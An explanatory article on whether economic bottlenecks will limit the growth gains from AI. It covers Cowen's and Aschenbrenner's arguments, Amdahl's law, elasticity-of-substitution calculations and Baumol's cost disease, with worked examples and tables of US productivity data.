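# Economic bottleneck arguments about AI: do scarce inputs absorb the gains from automation?

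## What does the bottleneck argument about AI claim?

Bottleneck arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern the gap between what the technology can do and what an economy gains from it. Producing almost anything takes many steps and inputs. AI improves some of them much faster than others, and those it doesn't improve limit total output. Economists who reason this way often expect output to rise only modestly, even when they expect AI to become extremely capable. Many people who build AI expect far more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published scenarios in which gross domestic product (GDP) grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle compares the 15.4% figure to the growth that turned China from a poor farming society into a high-technology economy in 25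 years.

A small example shows most of the reasoning. Suppose a medical device company's team spends nine months designing each device and then three months winning approval for it, so the company brings out one device a year. If AI makes design instant, the team can work on approvals all year and bring out four. Better design software can't raise output any further, but halving the approval time to six weeks would now double it to eight devices a year. Before AI, the same halving would have cut the cycle from twelve months to ten and a half and raised output by about 14%.

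Design and approval are *tasks*, steps in production that people or machines can do. *Inputs* are what production uses, here the team's labour, its computers, electricity and the regulator's official approvals. Once design is instant, approval is the *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, meaning the input or task that currently limits output. More of it raises output, while more of the others barely does. The two tasks are also *complements*, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. For example, a thousand unapproved designs put no device on the market. Economists measure how easily one input or task can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high for butter and margarine but close to zero for design and approval. When it is below one, every input is essential and the scarcest limits total output.

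The company's output rose fourfold because the team reallocated nine months of work from design to approvals. This worked only because the regulator had time to examine four devices. If the regulator had only had enough staff to examine one device a year, output would have stayed at one a year, even with instant design.

Those two endings correspond to two claims that are both called the bottleneck argument. The strong claim is that whatever constraint remains will expand to absorb the gains, so clearing one obstacle only brings the economy up against the next. The weaker claim is that gains will be smaller and slower than one would expect from the improvement in AI. The company with the patient regulator fits only the weaker claim, because its output did rise when design became infinitely faster, but only fourfold.

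The economist Tyler Cowen came close to the strong claim in a remark to *The Economist*, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025). He said that as AI gets stronger, the shortcomings of the other inputs to production become more limiting, and he named energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. The economists Moll and Imas defend the weaker claim in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, so this baseline is far from stagnation.

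Computing is the usual historical example. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article in which the growth economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870. This is good evidence for the weaker claim but much less so for the strong one, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without computers. A run of great inventions may have been needed to keep growth at 2%.

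Neither claim requires doubting AI's abilities. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, grants that machines smarter than people have arrived and observes that daily life has hardly changed. Bottlenecks are one explanation. Another is that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The available data about an election, for example, may hold only so much information, and a smarter forecaster cannot extract more than is there. Faster approvals would help with bottlenecks but not with diminishing returns. Productivity figures cannot yet show which explanation is right. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, but also that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and bottlenecks cannot limit the gains from a tool that firms have not yet adopted.

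### Cowen's case and the replies to it

Cowen, who is enthusiastic about AI, has made the best-known version of the argument. In an interview released in January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not bring growth of 20% a year or more. Cowen replied that he expects large parts of the US economy to use AI badly. He put government consumption at 18% of the economy, healthcare at almost 20% and education at 6 to 7%. He also included nonprofit organisations, without giving a figure, and estimated the total at half. He thought that replacing institutions that fail to use AI would take perhaps 30 years, and that rapid growth in the less regulated sectors would meanwhile raise overall growth only a little. Cowen called his numbers guesses. The true share is probably somewhat under half, because the categories overlap (a state school is both government and education, and many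 American hospitals are nonprofits).

A more general point underlies the list of sectors. Cowen treats cost disease, the tendency of services with stagnant productivity to grow relatively more expensive, as one instance of it. Suppose production needs five factors and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes abundant. The other four then matter more, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. Cowen gave the example of clean water. Much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks a reliable supply, even though the knowledge needed to provide one is not scarce.

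The following month, Cowen (2025) set out and extended the argument in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines would still depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approves them. (Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, likewise argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.) Cowen also expects human co-workers to slow AI down. He draws on the O-ring model, in which the worst performer can set the productivity of the whole group, as when a basketball team's weakest defender lets the other side keep scoring. He expects people to soon become the worst performers wherever they work alongside AI, so that most of the extra ability of each new model is wasted. He also expects people to resist AI, and when asked in the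 interview for specific bottlenecks, he pointed to the audience.

Cowen therefore estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He still held this view in a May 2026 keynote, where he spoke of growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 40 years, an economy growing at 2.5% is about 22% larger than one growing at 2%. Cowen calls such a difference enormous in the long run but barely noticeable in any one year.

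Cowen's estimate does not follow from his reasons. Slow hospitals, drug approval and exasperating colleagues are grounds for expecting much less than 20%, but they are equally consistent with one extra percentage point of growth, or three. Cowen describes the estimate as "very much a guess" and thinks that the standard growth models cannot give a reliable answer. He bases it on the history of North American growth, which has seldom strayed far from 2% through every change in technology, for reasons he says he cannot satisfactorily model.

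Patel first attacked the cost-disease step. Barbers' wages rise along with everyone else's because labour is limited and a fast-growing sector bids for it. AI would be new labour, available everywhere, so every barbershop and restaurant could have 1,000 times the workers. Cowen returned to his five factors. Patel's reply seems right if the AI comes with robots that can cut hair, because a shortage of workers would then no longer hold back the slow sectors. It is weaker against scarce energy, scarce permits or customers' limited hours. When Patel said he would make many more podcasts with advanced AI, Cowen said he would listen, but that his own time would be the bottleneck.

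Patel then pointed to past accelerations. He argued that a farmer in 2000 BC could also have listed bottlenecks, yet growth rose to 2% a year after the Industrial Revolution, and China managed about 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that growth during the Industrial Revolution itself was typically about 1.5%, and that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. China's record does show that factories, roads and government bureaucracy can all expand at 10% a year for a long time, which counts against the idea that institutions must always hold growth near 2%. But China was largely adopting techniques that richer countries had already developed, and a country at the frontier can't grow that way.

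Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in a commentary on the interview that Cowen treats the demand for intelligence as fixed. He called this the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a set amount of work, so that every newcomer takes somebody's job. The objection is not quite fair to the five-factor argument, which requires only that extra intelligence loses value while the other factors stay as they are. But those factors might not stay as they are, because people with abundant, cheap intelligence would presumably use some of it to find more energy or to design drug trials that need fewer patients.

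### Automating research first

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an ambitious case against the bottleneck argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He accepts the economists' model: machines took over roughly 80% of the work that people did in 1800, but growth did not explode because people moved into the remaining 20%, which then limited growth. But he argues that "we don't need to automate everything—just AI research" to get past this limit.

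AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code for experiments and interpret the results, all of which they can do at a computer. In Aschenbrenner's argument, once AI can do the whole job, a developer could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He equates this with a gain of 100,000-fold or more in effective computing power. The much more capable systems that result would then work on the other constraints. They would take over the remaining kinds of mental work, solve robotics (which he considers mainly a software problem) and speed up research in every field, until the economy grew by 30% a year or more. Barbers might still cut hair without AI early on, but this would not slow the research that would eventually produce a robot barber.

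Aschenbrenner concedes several bottlenecks. Experiments need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, so he expects a million times more research effort to speed up progress roughly tenfold. The last few parts of a researcher's job to be automated could delay progress for a couple of years. Regulation might also keep human lawyers and doctors in place, and a society alarmed by the pace might obstruct the new factories. These legal and political barriers are much of what worries Cowen, since research that produces a better drug does not by itself change the law under which a regulator approves it. *Situational Awareness* suggests only that competition, in military production for instance, might force governments to remove such barriers.

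A less dramatic reply relies on ordinary incentives. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that whatever stays scarce becomes expensive, so investors will direct money and research toward automating it. He added that a raw material could stop growth only if it were vital, hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort could not raise its supply tenfold. Clancy answered that firms have had an incentive to automate expensive work for a century, and that they responded and research spending rose, but the growth rate stayed the same. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as crops that need a season to grow, diseases that take years to progress, skills that nobody has recorded as data, audiences who want live performers, and professional licences. He thinks no single one would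 prevent very fast growth, but together they might, and in his experience solving old problems tends to bring new ones.

History supports Clancy, but in the past machines took over tasks a few at a time, and Besiroglu argued that sufficiently general AI could take over many at once. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes part of the disagreement to economists' models. In a leading one, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks together, so research cannot be directed at the bottleneck. Moll and Imas list what double-digit growth would require all at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on the things that machines make cheap, buyers for the output and firms willing to invest, no ruinous cyber incidents, and AI that automates research. Aschenbrenner's chain of events would provide the automated research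 and, if he is right about robots, much of the other automation, but it would not ensure that people want to buy what the machines produce.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

Patel asked Cowen whether the bottlenecks would "eat all that away". People also say that a scarce input absorbs the gains from automation, which can mean quite different things.

People who make the bottleneck argument may mean that output stops rising. For example, if a regulator examines only one of a device company's products a year, patients still get one new device a year even if design becomes instant.

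People who say that a scarce input absorbs the gains may mean that it takes a growing share of time or spending. At the company with the more accommodating regulator, approval went from a quarter of the team's year to all of it, taking up every hour that AI saved. Yet the company now makes four devices in the time it used to take to make one. Whole economies can follow the same pattern. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that only writes essays and constructs buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster, but the economy only doubles in size. If each activity began with half of the work, construction ends up with 99% of it. Tim Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, points out that healthcare, education and restaurant meals take a growing share of total spending because productivity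 rose so much in farming, manufacturing and calculation.

Or they may mean that the owners of the scarce input collect the income. Suppose every approval requires a report from a licensed laboratory, and only one laboratory has a licence. Output still quadruples, but the laboratory can raise its fee until it takes nearly all the profit on the three additional devices. If a public office did the same work for a small fixed fee, nobody would collect that income, and the scarcity would cause a waiting list instead.

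Cowen observes that slow sectors account for half of spending in the economy and will account for more. But a country can spend a rising share of its income on hospitals and still have more medical care, food and computers than before. To conclude that growth will be slow, Cowen must also assume that hospitals will keep improving slowly.

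## How much can output rise when only one part speeds up?

The device company that went from one device a year to four obeyed a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a fraction p of a job runs k times faster while the rest runs at its old speed. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If the job used to take one hour, the denominator is the time it takes now, in hours. With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the improved part shrinks from 0.9 of an hour to 0.09, the untouched part still takes 0.1, and the job runs 5.3 times faster. With k = 100 it runs 9.2 times faster. However large k gets, the job can't run more than 10 times faster, because the untouched part still takes 0.1 of an hour. For the device company p was 0.75, because design took nine months out of twelve, so the whole process could run at most four times faster.

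Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument without equations. He was answering engineers who thought that computers could advance only by linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping steps seemed to have to follow one another, so extra processors would not speed them up. Amdahl thought that a specially built machine might halve the 40% but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original level. He therefore put the maximum speed at five to seven times that of a machine that did everything in sequence.

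Amdahl thought bottlenecks could be overcome. In the same paper, he remarked that engineers had repeatedly got past obstacles in sequential machines, although it was always hard to foresee how. His law gives the maximum gain from one improvement while the rest of the job stays the same, but it doesn't predict whether or when the rest will improve.

### A bigger job in the same time

Twenty-one years later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break the rule. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for those figures. The group measured speed-ups of 1,016 for a simulation of fluid flow, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,021 for stress in a beam.

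Scientists who get a computer a thousand times more powerful usually use it to run a finer grid or more time steps, rather than to finish the old problem in a thousandth of the time. They enlarge the problem until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine's power, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. Let p be the fraction of its time that a machine with k processors spends on the parallel part. A single processor would need (1 − p) + pk times as long to do the same enlarged job. With p = 0.996 and k = 1,024, that is about 1,020 times as long.

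Both formulas are correct. Putting the enlarged job's smaller sequential share into Amdahl's formula gives 1,020 again. Amdahl asked how much sooner a given job would finish, and Gustafson asked how much more work people could do in a given time.

The economic counterpart of Gustafson's reply is that people use more of whatever has become cheaper. A device company with instant design could simulate a thousand versions of each device and submit the best one, rather than submit the same designs sooner. Each approval would then yield a better product. But Gustafson counted every unit of computing work equally, whereas patients would value the thousandth version of a device less than the second. How much an economy gains in this way depends on how well more design can make up for few approvals, which the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures.

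### From the weakest input to a constant elasticity

A production function is a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. In the simplest version for the device company, output equals the number of designs or the number of approvals, whichever is smaller. More of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, so σ, the elasticity of substitution, is zero.

Most production is less rigid. A company with spare designers could prepare its applications so thoroughly that the regulator gets through them faster. Economists usually allow for this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two groups of tasks, performed in quantities X and Z, it is

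Y = (a·X^((σ−1)/σ) + b·Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, and a and b are weights that add up to one. The elasticity has an exact meaning here: when X becomes 1% cheaper relative to Z, firms use about σ% more X for each unit of Z. "Constant" means that σ is the same whether X is scarce or plentiful.

At σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and the function becomes Y = 1/(a/X + b/Z). With equal weights and one unit of each task, output is 1. Doubling X raises output to 1.33, multiplying X by ten raises it to 1.82, and unlimited X raises it to 2. Whenever σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so the X term shrinks toward zero as X grows, and the Z term limits output. At σ = 0.2, unlimited X raises output only to 1.19. As σ approaches zero, the gain disappears and the function returns to the rule that the weakest input determines output.

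Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same CES function to a range of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. They call these tasks weak links, meaning that each is essential and holds down the value of all the others when it is done slowly or badly. In their simplest version, if every task but one were unlimited, output would equal the quantity of the remaining task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe work in more detail, as a sequence of steps that people do by hand, do with AI's help or hand over to AI in unbroken runs. Their model also has a CES representation.

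### The gain when nothing else moves

Suppose that AI makes some tasks unlimited, and that these tasks have a cost share of s, meaning that a fraction s of total spending goes to them. In a competitive market, each group's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the outer brackets of the CES function. Choose units in which output and that sum both start at 1. The tasks that AI will improve then contribute s, and all the others contribute 1 − s. As the improved tasks become unlimited, their contribution falls to zero and the sum falls to 1 − s. Applying the outer exponent gives the new level of output, as a multiple of the old:

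gain without reallocation = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti derive this formula "assuming no other changes" and apply it first to software. They put software at about 2% of GDP, partly because the industry category that contains it, publishing, made up less than 1.7% in 2021. Unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3.

Charles Jones (2026) condensed this into a rule in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni. The rule is that unlimited amounts of a task raise GDP by that task's share of GDP. It holds only for small shares and only at σ = 0.5. For a small share s, the percentage gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1 − σ), so at σ = 0.75 it is three times the share.

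The 2% also covers only the tasks that software performs today. If cheap programming leads to software that does the accounts or drives lorries, s should include those tasks too. So we can't use the example to estimate how much the economy would gain from AI that programs better than people do.

Jones and Tonetti's second example is much larger. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose half of this pays for cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do at a computer, so s is one third. At σ = 0.3, they report unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 18%, though exact arithmetic gives 19%.

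This result depends little on the assumption that cognitive work is unlimited. Doubling the amount of cognitive work would raise output by 14%, and a tenfold increase would bring the gain within 0.2 percentage points of the limit. If σ = 0.3 and nothing else changes, it therefore makes little difference to output whether AI becomes twice as capable or a million times as capable.

The effect of an extra 19% of output on annual growth depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. Spread over ten years, it would add almost 1.8 percentage points a year, more than three times Cowen's estimate of half a point. Growth would then fall back, because the formula describes a one-time increase in the level of output.

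### The gain when freed workers and machines move

For cognitive work, "no other changes" is a strong assumption. Pay for this work makes up a third of GDP today, and the calculation assumes that once AI takes over, the programmers, accountants, lawyers and others who did it neither retrain nor work elsewhere, and so produce nothing. Most of them would presumably look for other jobs, as farm workers did when machines took over their work.

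Suppose instead that all inputs move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the inputs already in place. Economists call this reallocation. Before automation, the remaining tasks used a fraction 1 − s of all inputs. Now they use everything, so the amount of each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Once the automated tasks are unlimited, output rises in proportion to the remaining ones, so it grows by this factor too. Multiplying the earlier gain by 1/(1 − s) gives

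gain with reallocation = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)).

For cognitive work, the extra factor is 1.5, so output rises by about 78% (1.19 × 1.5 ≈ 1.78) instead of 19%. For software at σ = 0.5, the gain rises from 2% to about 4%. Improvements in AI also keep raising output for longer, because each one frees more workers. If AI doubled productivity in cognitive work and the freed workers moved, output would rise by 22%. A tenfold improvement would raise it by 56%.

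Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their own account of past automation, where the exponent 1/(1 − σ) measures the benefit of concentrating workers on the shrinking set of tasks that machines cannot do. Their simulations of future growth also let workers move. They present the 18% as a warm-up exercise, so it is not their forecast for an economy in which office workers find other work.

The 78% is an upper figure because it assumes that former office workers would be as productive in the remaining jobs as the people already doing them. If they were only half as productive, the gain would be 49%. Retraining a tax accountant as an electrician, for example, might narrow the gap, but it takes years, and people produce little while they train. Some workers would also have to move to another city, where their licence to practise may not be valid.

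The formula also assumes that people can take over work that machines do now. In the cognitive-work example, the remaining two thirds of GDP is split equally between manual labour and capital such as machines and buildings. Former office workers could double the number of people on building sites, but not the number of cranes. If manual labour doubled and capital stayed fixed, output would rise by 48%, even with every newcomer fully productive. The gain would grow if firms bought more cranes over time.

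Old equipment and old habits also slow the change. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around electric power a "long-delayed and far from automatic business". Manufacturers did not complete the change until the 1940s. David was writing about how factories reorganised, which is weak evidence of how quickly an accountant can retrain, but both delays would keep output below the level the reallocation formula predicts for a long time.

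The formula fits a research laboratory better than a whole economy, because a laboratory can shift spending from one task to another at current prices. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, obtains the same result for a laboratory with a fixed budget. He considers fixed prices a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy, so research spending hardly affects wages.

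All of this holds technology in the remaining tasks fixed. If nurses and electricians also became more productive, output could exceed the "upper" figure. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine performs each task, but Coey suggests that people may do the difficult tasks together with AI and get better at them as it improves. Making all the non-cognitive tasks 1% more productive would raise output by about two thirds of 1% today, but by the full 1% once cognitive work was unlimited.

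### Where Amdahl's law fits

Amdahl's law is a special case of both formulas. As σ approaches zero, the exponent in the reallocation formula approaches one and the gain becomes 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's limit with s in place of p. This case describes a computer well because the job needs all its steps in fixed proportions, and a processor can switch from one step to the next without the retraining or relocation a worker might need.

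The formula without reallocation gives the same 1/(1 − s) when σ = 0.5. The gain then arises because the plentiful tasks partly make up for the scarce ones. The two results also agree for any finite k. Gustafson's formula is the case without reallocation in which the parts of the job are perfect substitutes (σ is infinite).

In both endings of the device company example, σ is close to 0 and s = 0.75. The reallocation formula gives the fourfold rise in output that followed when the team could move to approvals. When the regulator could examine only one device a year, the formula without reallocation applies, and its exponent is zero, so output does not rise.

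Amdahl's law, sometimes cited as the pessimistic case for AI, gives a gain of 50% when a third of the economy speeds up without limit. This is far more than Jones and Tonetti's 19% because the law assumes that freed resources move immediately to the next task. If those resources are fully productive there, Amdahl's limit is the minimum gain from making some tasks unlimited, and any scope for substitution adds to it.

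### How much the answer depends on σ

The table shows output as a multiple of its old level after tasks with cost share s become unlimited. In each cell, the number before the slash is the multiple if all other inputs stay where they were, and the number after it is the multiple if the freed inputs move to the remaining tasks and are equally productive there.

| Cost share s | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
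|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 1.04 | 1.06 / 1.08 |
| One third | 1.00 / 1.50 | 1.19 / 1.78 | 1.50 / 2.25 | 3.38 / 5.06 |
| Half | 1.00 / 2.00 | 1.35 / 2.69 | 2.00 / 4.00 | 8.00 / 16.0 |
| 90% | 1.00 / 10.0 | 2.68 / 26.8 | 10.0 / 100 | 1,000 / 10,000 |

The choice of σ hardly matters for software, since every figure in the row is small. It matters a lot for cognitive work, and economists have not settled on a value. Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), had a baseline of σ = 0.5 and a gain of 50% from cognitive work. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3. According to a July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later draft has σ = 0.2, which would reduce the gain to 11%. The predicted benefit of the same hypothetical technology thus fell by more than three quarters within months,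 only because σ changed. With reallocation the drop is proportionally smaller, from 125% to 66%.

The assumed share of cognitive labour has also changed. Conversable Economist reports that in Charles Jones's published essay, it is 50% of inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19%. That result fits an elasticity of σ = 0.2 without reallocation. It is close to the March figure only because the larger share raises the gain about as much as the lower elasticity reduces it.

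Gains grow slowly at first down the table and then very fast. Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth can accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. In his talk, Jones pictured a chain of 20 links and said that making 17 of them infinitely strong might have modest effects. If each link has an equal cost share and σ = 0.3, output rises to 2.3 times its old level without reallocation and 15 times with it. An increase to 2.3 times might count as modest if it took several decades, but an increase to 15 times would not.

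The Bayesian Investor post argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to bring this about by around 2030. It therefore predicts that the economy will soon be in the table's bottom row or below it. If so, the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than Jones and Tonetti's examples suggest. But σ would still matter for whatever remained scarce, which the post expects to include energy. At a share of 90%, the difference between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 is still almost fourfold.

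A single σ for the whole economy is a strong assumption, because software may replace a filing clerk easily and a roofer hardly at all. No one knows, either, whether an elasticity that fits ordinary price changes would still hold if a third of all work became practically free.

### Why the ceiling vanishes at σ = 1

In both formulas the exponent grows without limit as σ approaches one, and so does the output possible with unlimited software. A task's share of spending determines how much its next improvement raises output. If software has a 2% share, 1% more software raises output by 0.02%. When σ is below one, the price of a task that becomes abundant falls faster than people buy more of it, so its share shrinks and each further improvement adds less, until the gains are negligible.

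When σ = 1, the fall in software's price exactly offsets the rise in its quantity, so its share stays at 2% however plentiful it becomes. The function is then Y = X^s · Z^(1−s), and every doubling of X raises output by the same percentage. When σ is above 1, software's share grows as it becomes more plentiful, and production could continue even without the scarce tasks.

Jones and Tonetti use this result to argue that σ below one is the natural case, since unlimited software, with nothing else new, would plainly not make an economy infinitely rich. This is a good argument about unlimited software, but it shows much less about improvements that anyone might achieve. Even at σ = 1, each doubling of software would raise output by only 1.4%, and 100 million times as much software as today would raise it by about 45%.

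## What is Baumol's cost disease, and does it slow growth?

Cost disease was the first reason Cowen gave Patel for expecting AI to raise growth only modestly. The economist William Baumol developed the idea with William Bowen while they were studying the finances of the performing arts. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) extended it to a whole economy and concluded that uneven productivity growth across sectors could bring overall growth down towards zero.

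Baumol divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting the hours. In teaching, people judge quality partly by the labour itself, which is why parents worry about a class of 50. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not want them to play it faster.

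### Two sectors and one wage

Baumol's model has two sectors and a single input, labour. Output per worker grows at a constant rate in the fast sector and never changes in the slow one. Because workers can move, both sectors pay about the same wage, which rises with productivity in the fast sector. A manufacturer can afford the higher wage because each worker makes more, but an orchestra pays it for the same half hour of music, so the cost of a concert relative to manufactured goods rises without limit.

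Whether workers move to the slow sector depends on how buyers respond. If buyers keep spending the same fraction of their income on each product, no workers move, and the slow sector's output becomes tiny compared with the fast sector's. Baumol thought something like this had happened to stately homes and hand-worked furniture. But if buyers want the two products in fixed proportion, workers have to move to the slow sector.

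Suppose 100 workers produce shirts and haircuts, which people consume in equal numbers. Each worker can make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, so 50 workers in each sector produce 50 of each. Shirt makers then become ten times as productive. To keep the numbers equal, about 91 workers now cut hair and nine make shirts, and people get about 91 of each product an hour. Haircuts now account for 91% of the workforce and 91% of spending, but people have 82% more of both products.

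This calculation is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5 and k = 10. Another tenfold improvement in shirt making would raise output by only 9%, and no improvement in shirt making could raise it above 100 of each. In Baumol's model, the economy's growth rate equals r times the fraction of workers still in the fast sector. If shirt makers' productivity grows by 4% a year, output at first grows by 2%. Almost 60 years later, when shirt makers are ten times as productive, it grows by less than 0.4%. If barbers also improved by 1% a year, growth would fall towards 1% rather than zero.

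People can still afford the slow product, despite the word "disease". In the example, the price of a haircut rises from one shirt to ten, but so does an hour's wage. People can afford more haircuts than before because shirts now take up only 9% of their spending, rather than half. In 1967, Baumol worried mostly about who would pay, since a society can refuse to pay for services it can afford. Cities provide schools, police and hospitals, all of them slow, so he expected city budgets to climb however well mayors ran them, while taxpayers could move to the suburbs.

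### What changes with substitution and capital

People rarely insist on fixed proportions. *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (Ngai and Pissarides, 2004) assumes that consumers substitute between many products with a constant elasticity σ. Employment in a sector with slow productivity growth then rises, relative to a fast one, at a rate of (1 − σ) times the gap between their productivity growth rates. With a gap of two percentage points and σ = 0.5, the slow sector's employment rises 1% a year relative to the fast sector's, while its relative output falls 1% a year. At σ = 0, as in the haircut example, relative employment grows at the full rate of the gap, and at σ = 1 it stays constant. A low σ fits the international comparisons the paper cites, in which services' share of spending changes much more than their share of real consumption.

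Ngai and Pissarides confirm that workers move to the slowest sector, but in their model the economy can keep growing at a steady rate, partly because they measure income in manufactured goods. By that measure, income in the haircut example rises tenfold, from the equivalent of 100 shirts to 1,000, although people have only 82% more of each product. Growth does slow if one measures GDP as statisticians do.

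The other part of the reason is capital, which Baumol left out to keep the model simple. In Ngai and Pissarides's model, the slow sectors also use machines, which manufacturers keep making cheaper. Suppose a third of income goes to capital and manufacturing productivity grows by 2% a year. Output per person in a service that makes no technical progress then eventually grows by about 1% a year, because its workers have more and more equipment. The model assumes that all sectors can use extra machines equally well, but a hospital benefits from them more than a horn quintet does, so the model overstates growth in services like the quintet.

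### How large has the drag been?

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), the economist William Nordhaus made an early estimate of the effect on growth, using data on US industries from 1948 to 2001. He calculated how fast US productivity would have grown with the mix of industries at the start of the period, and how fast with the mix at the end. Growth would have been 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year slower with the later mix, depending on the method, according to *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2022) by Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi.

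Their own estimate covers 63 industries from 1949 to 2019. They let each industry's productivity grow as it actually did but held its share of the economy at its 1948–52 average. With those shares fixed, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined, would have grown by 0.81% a year instead of 0.57%, making it 18% higher by 2019. The effect on labour productivity was smaller, with growth of 1.67% a year instead of 1.51%.

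| Period | TFP growth with the original industry mix (% a year) | Actual TFP growth (% a year) | Drag (percentage points) | Drag as a share of growth with the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 16% |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 32% |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 63% |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 40% |
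| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 51% |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 21% |

These figures are lower than Nordhaus's partly because they compare the original mix with the actual mix in each year rather than with the final mix. They also include the 2010s, when the drag was small, and adjust for differences in workers' skills.

A drag of 0.24 points is large relative to TFP growth but small relative to the growth in living standards, which also comes from investment and education. It is also an accounting result that uses the 1950 industry mix as its baseline. To keep that mix, Americans would have had to become several times richer without spending a larger share of their income on medical care, and there is little reason to think anyone would have wanted that.

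In Baumol's fixed-proportions model, the drag should keep growing, but in the data it peaked in the 1980s and then fell by almost three quarters. Some of the fall could be because the fast industries slowed down, so the economy lost less by moving away from them. But the drag also fell as a fraction of the growth the original mix of industries would have produced, from 63% in the 1980s to 21% in the 2010s.

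To explain the fall, Duernecker and colleagues divide the service sector, which now makes up about four fifths of the US economy, into two groups of industries. Labour productivity grew by 2.35% a year in the faster group and by 0.33% in the slower one. Goods and services as a whole are complements, so spending moved from goods to services, as Baumol expected. But the two groups of services are substitutes, so households buy more of the fast ones when the slow ones become expensive enough. Goods are also down to a fifth of the economy, which leaves little spending to move into services. Their model therefore predicts that the drag on growth will be smaller in future than in the past, and that growth will not fall to zero.

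Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) also expect the drag to shrink rapidly in the United States, but not in Europe, where some service industries with stagnant productivity have expanded a great deal.

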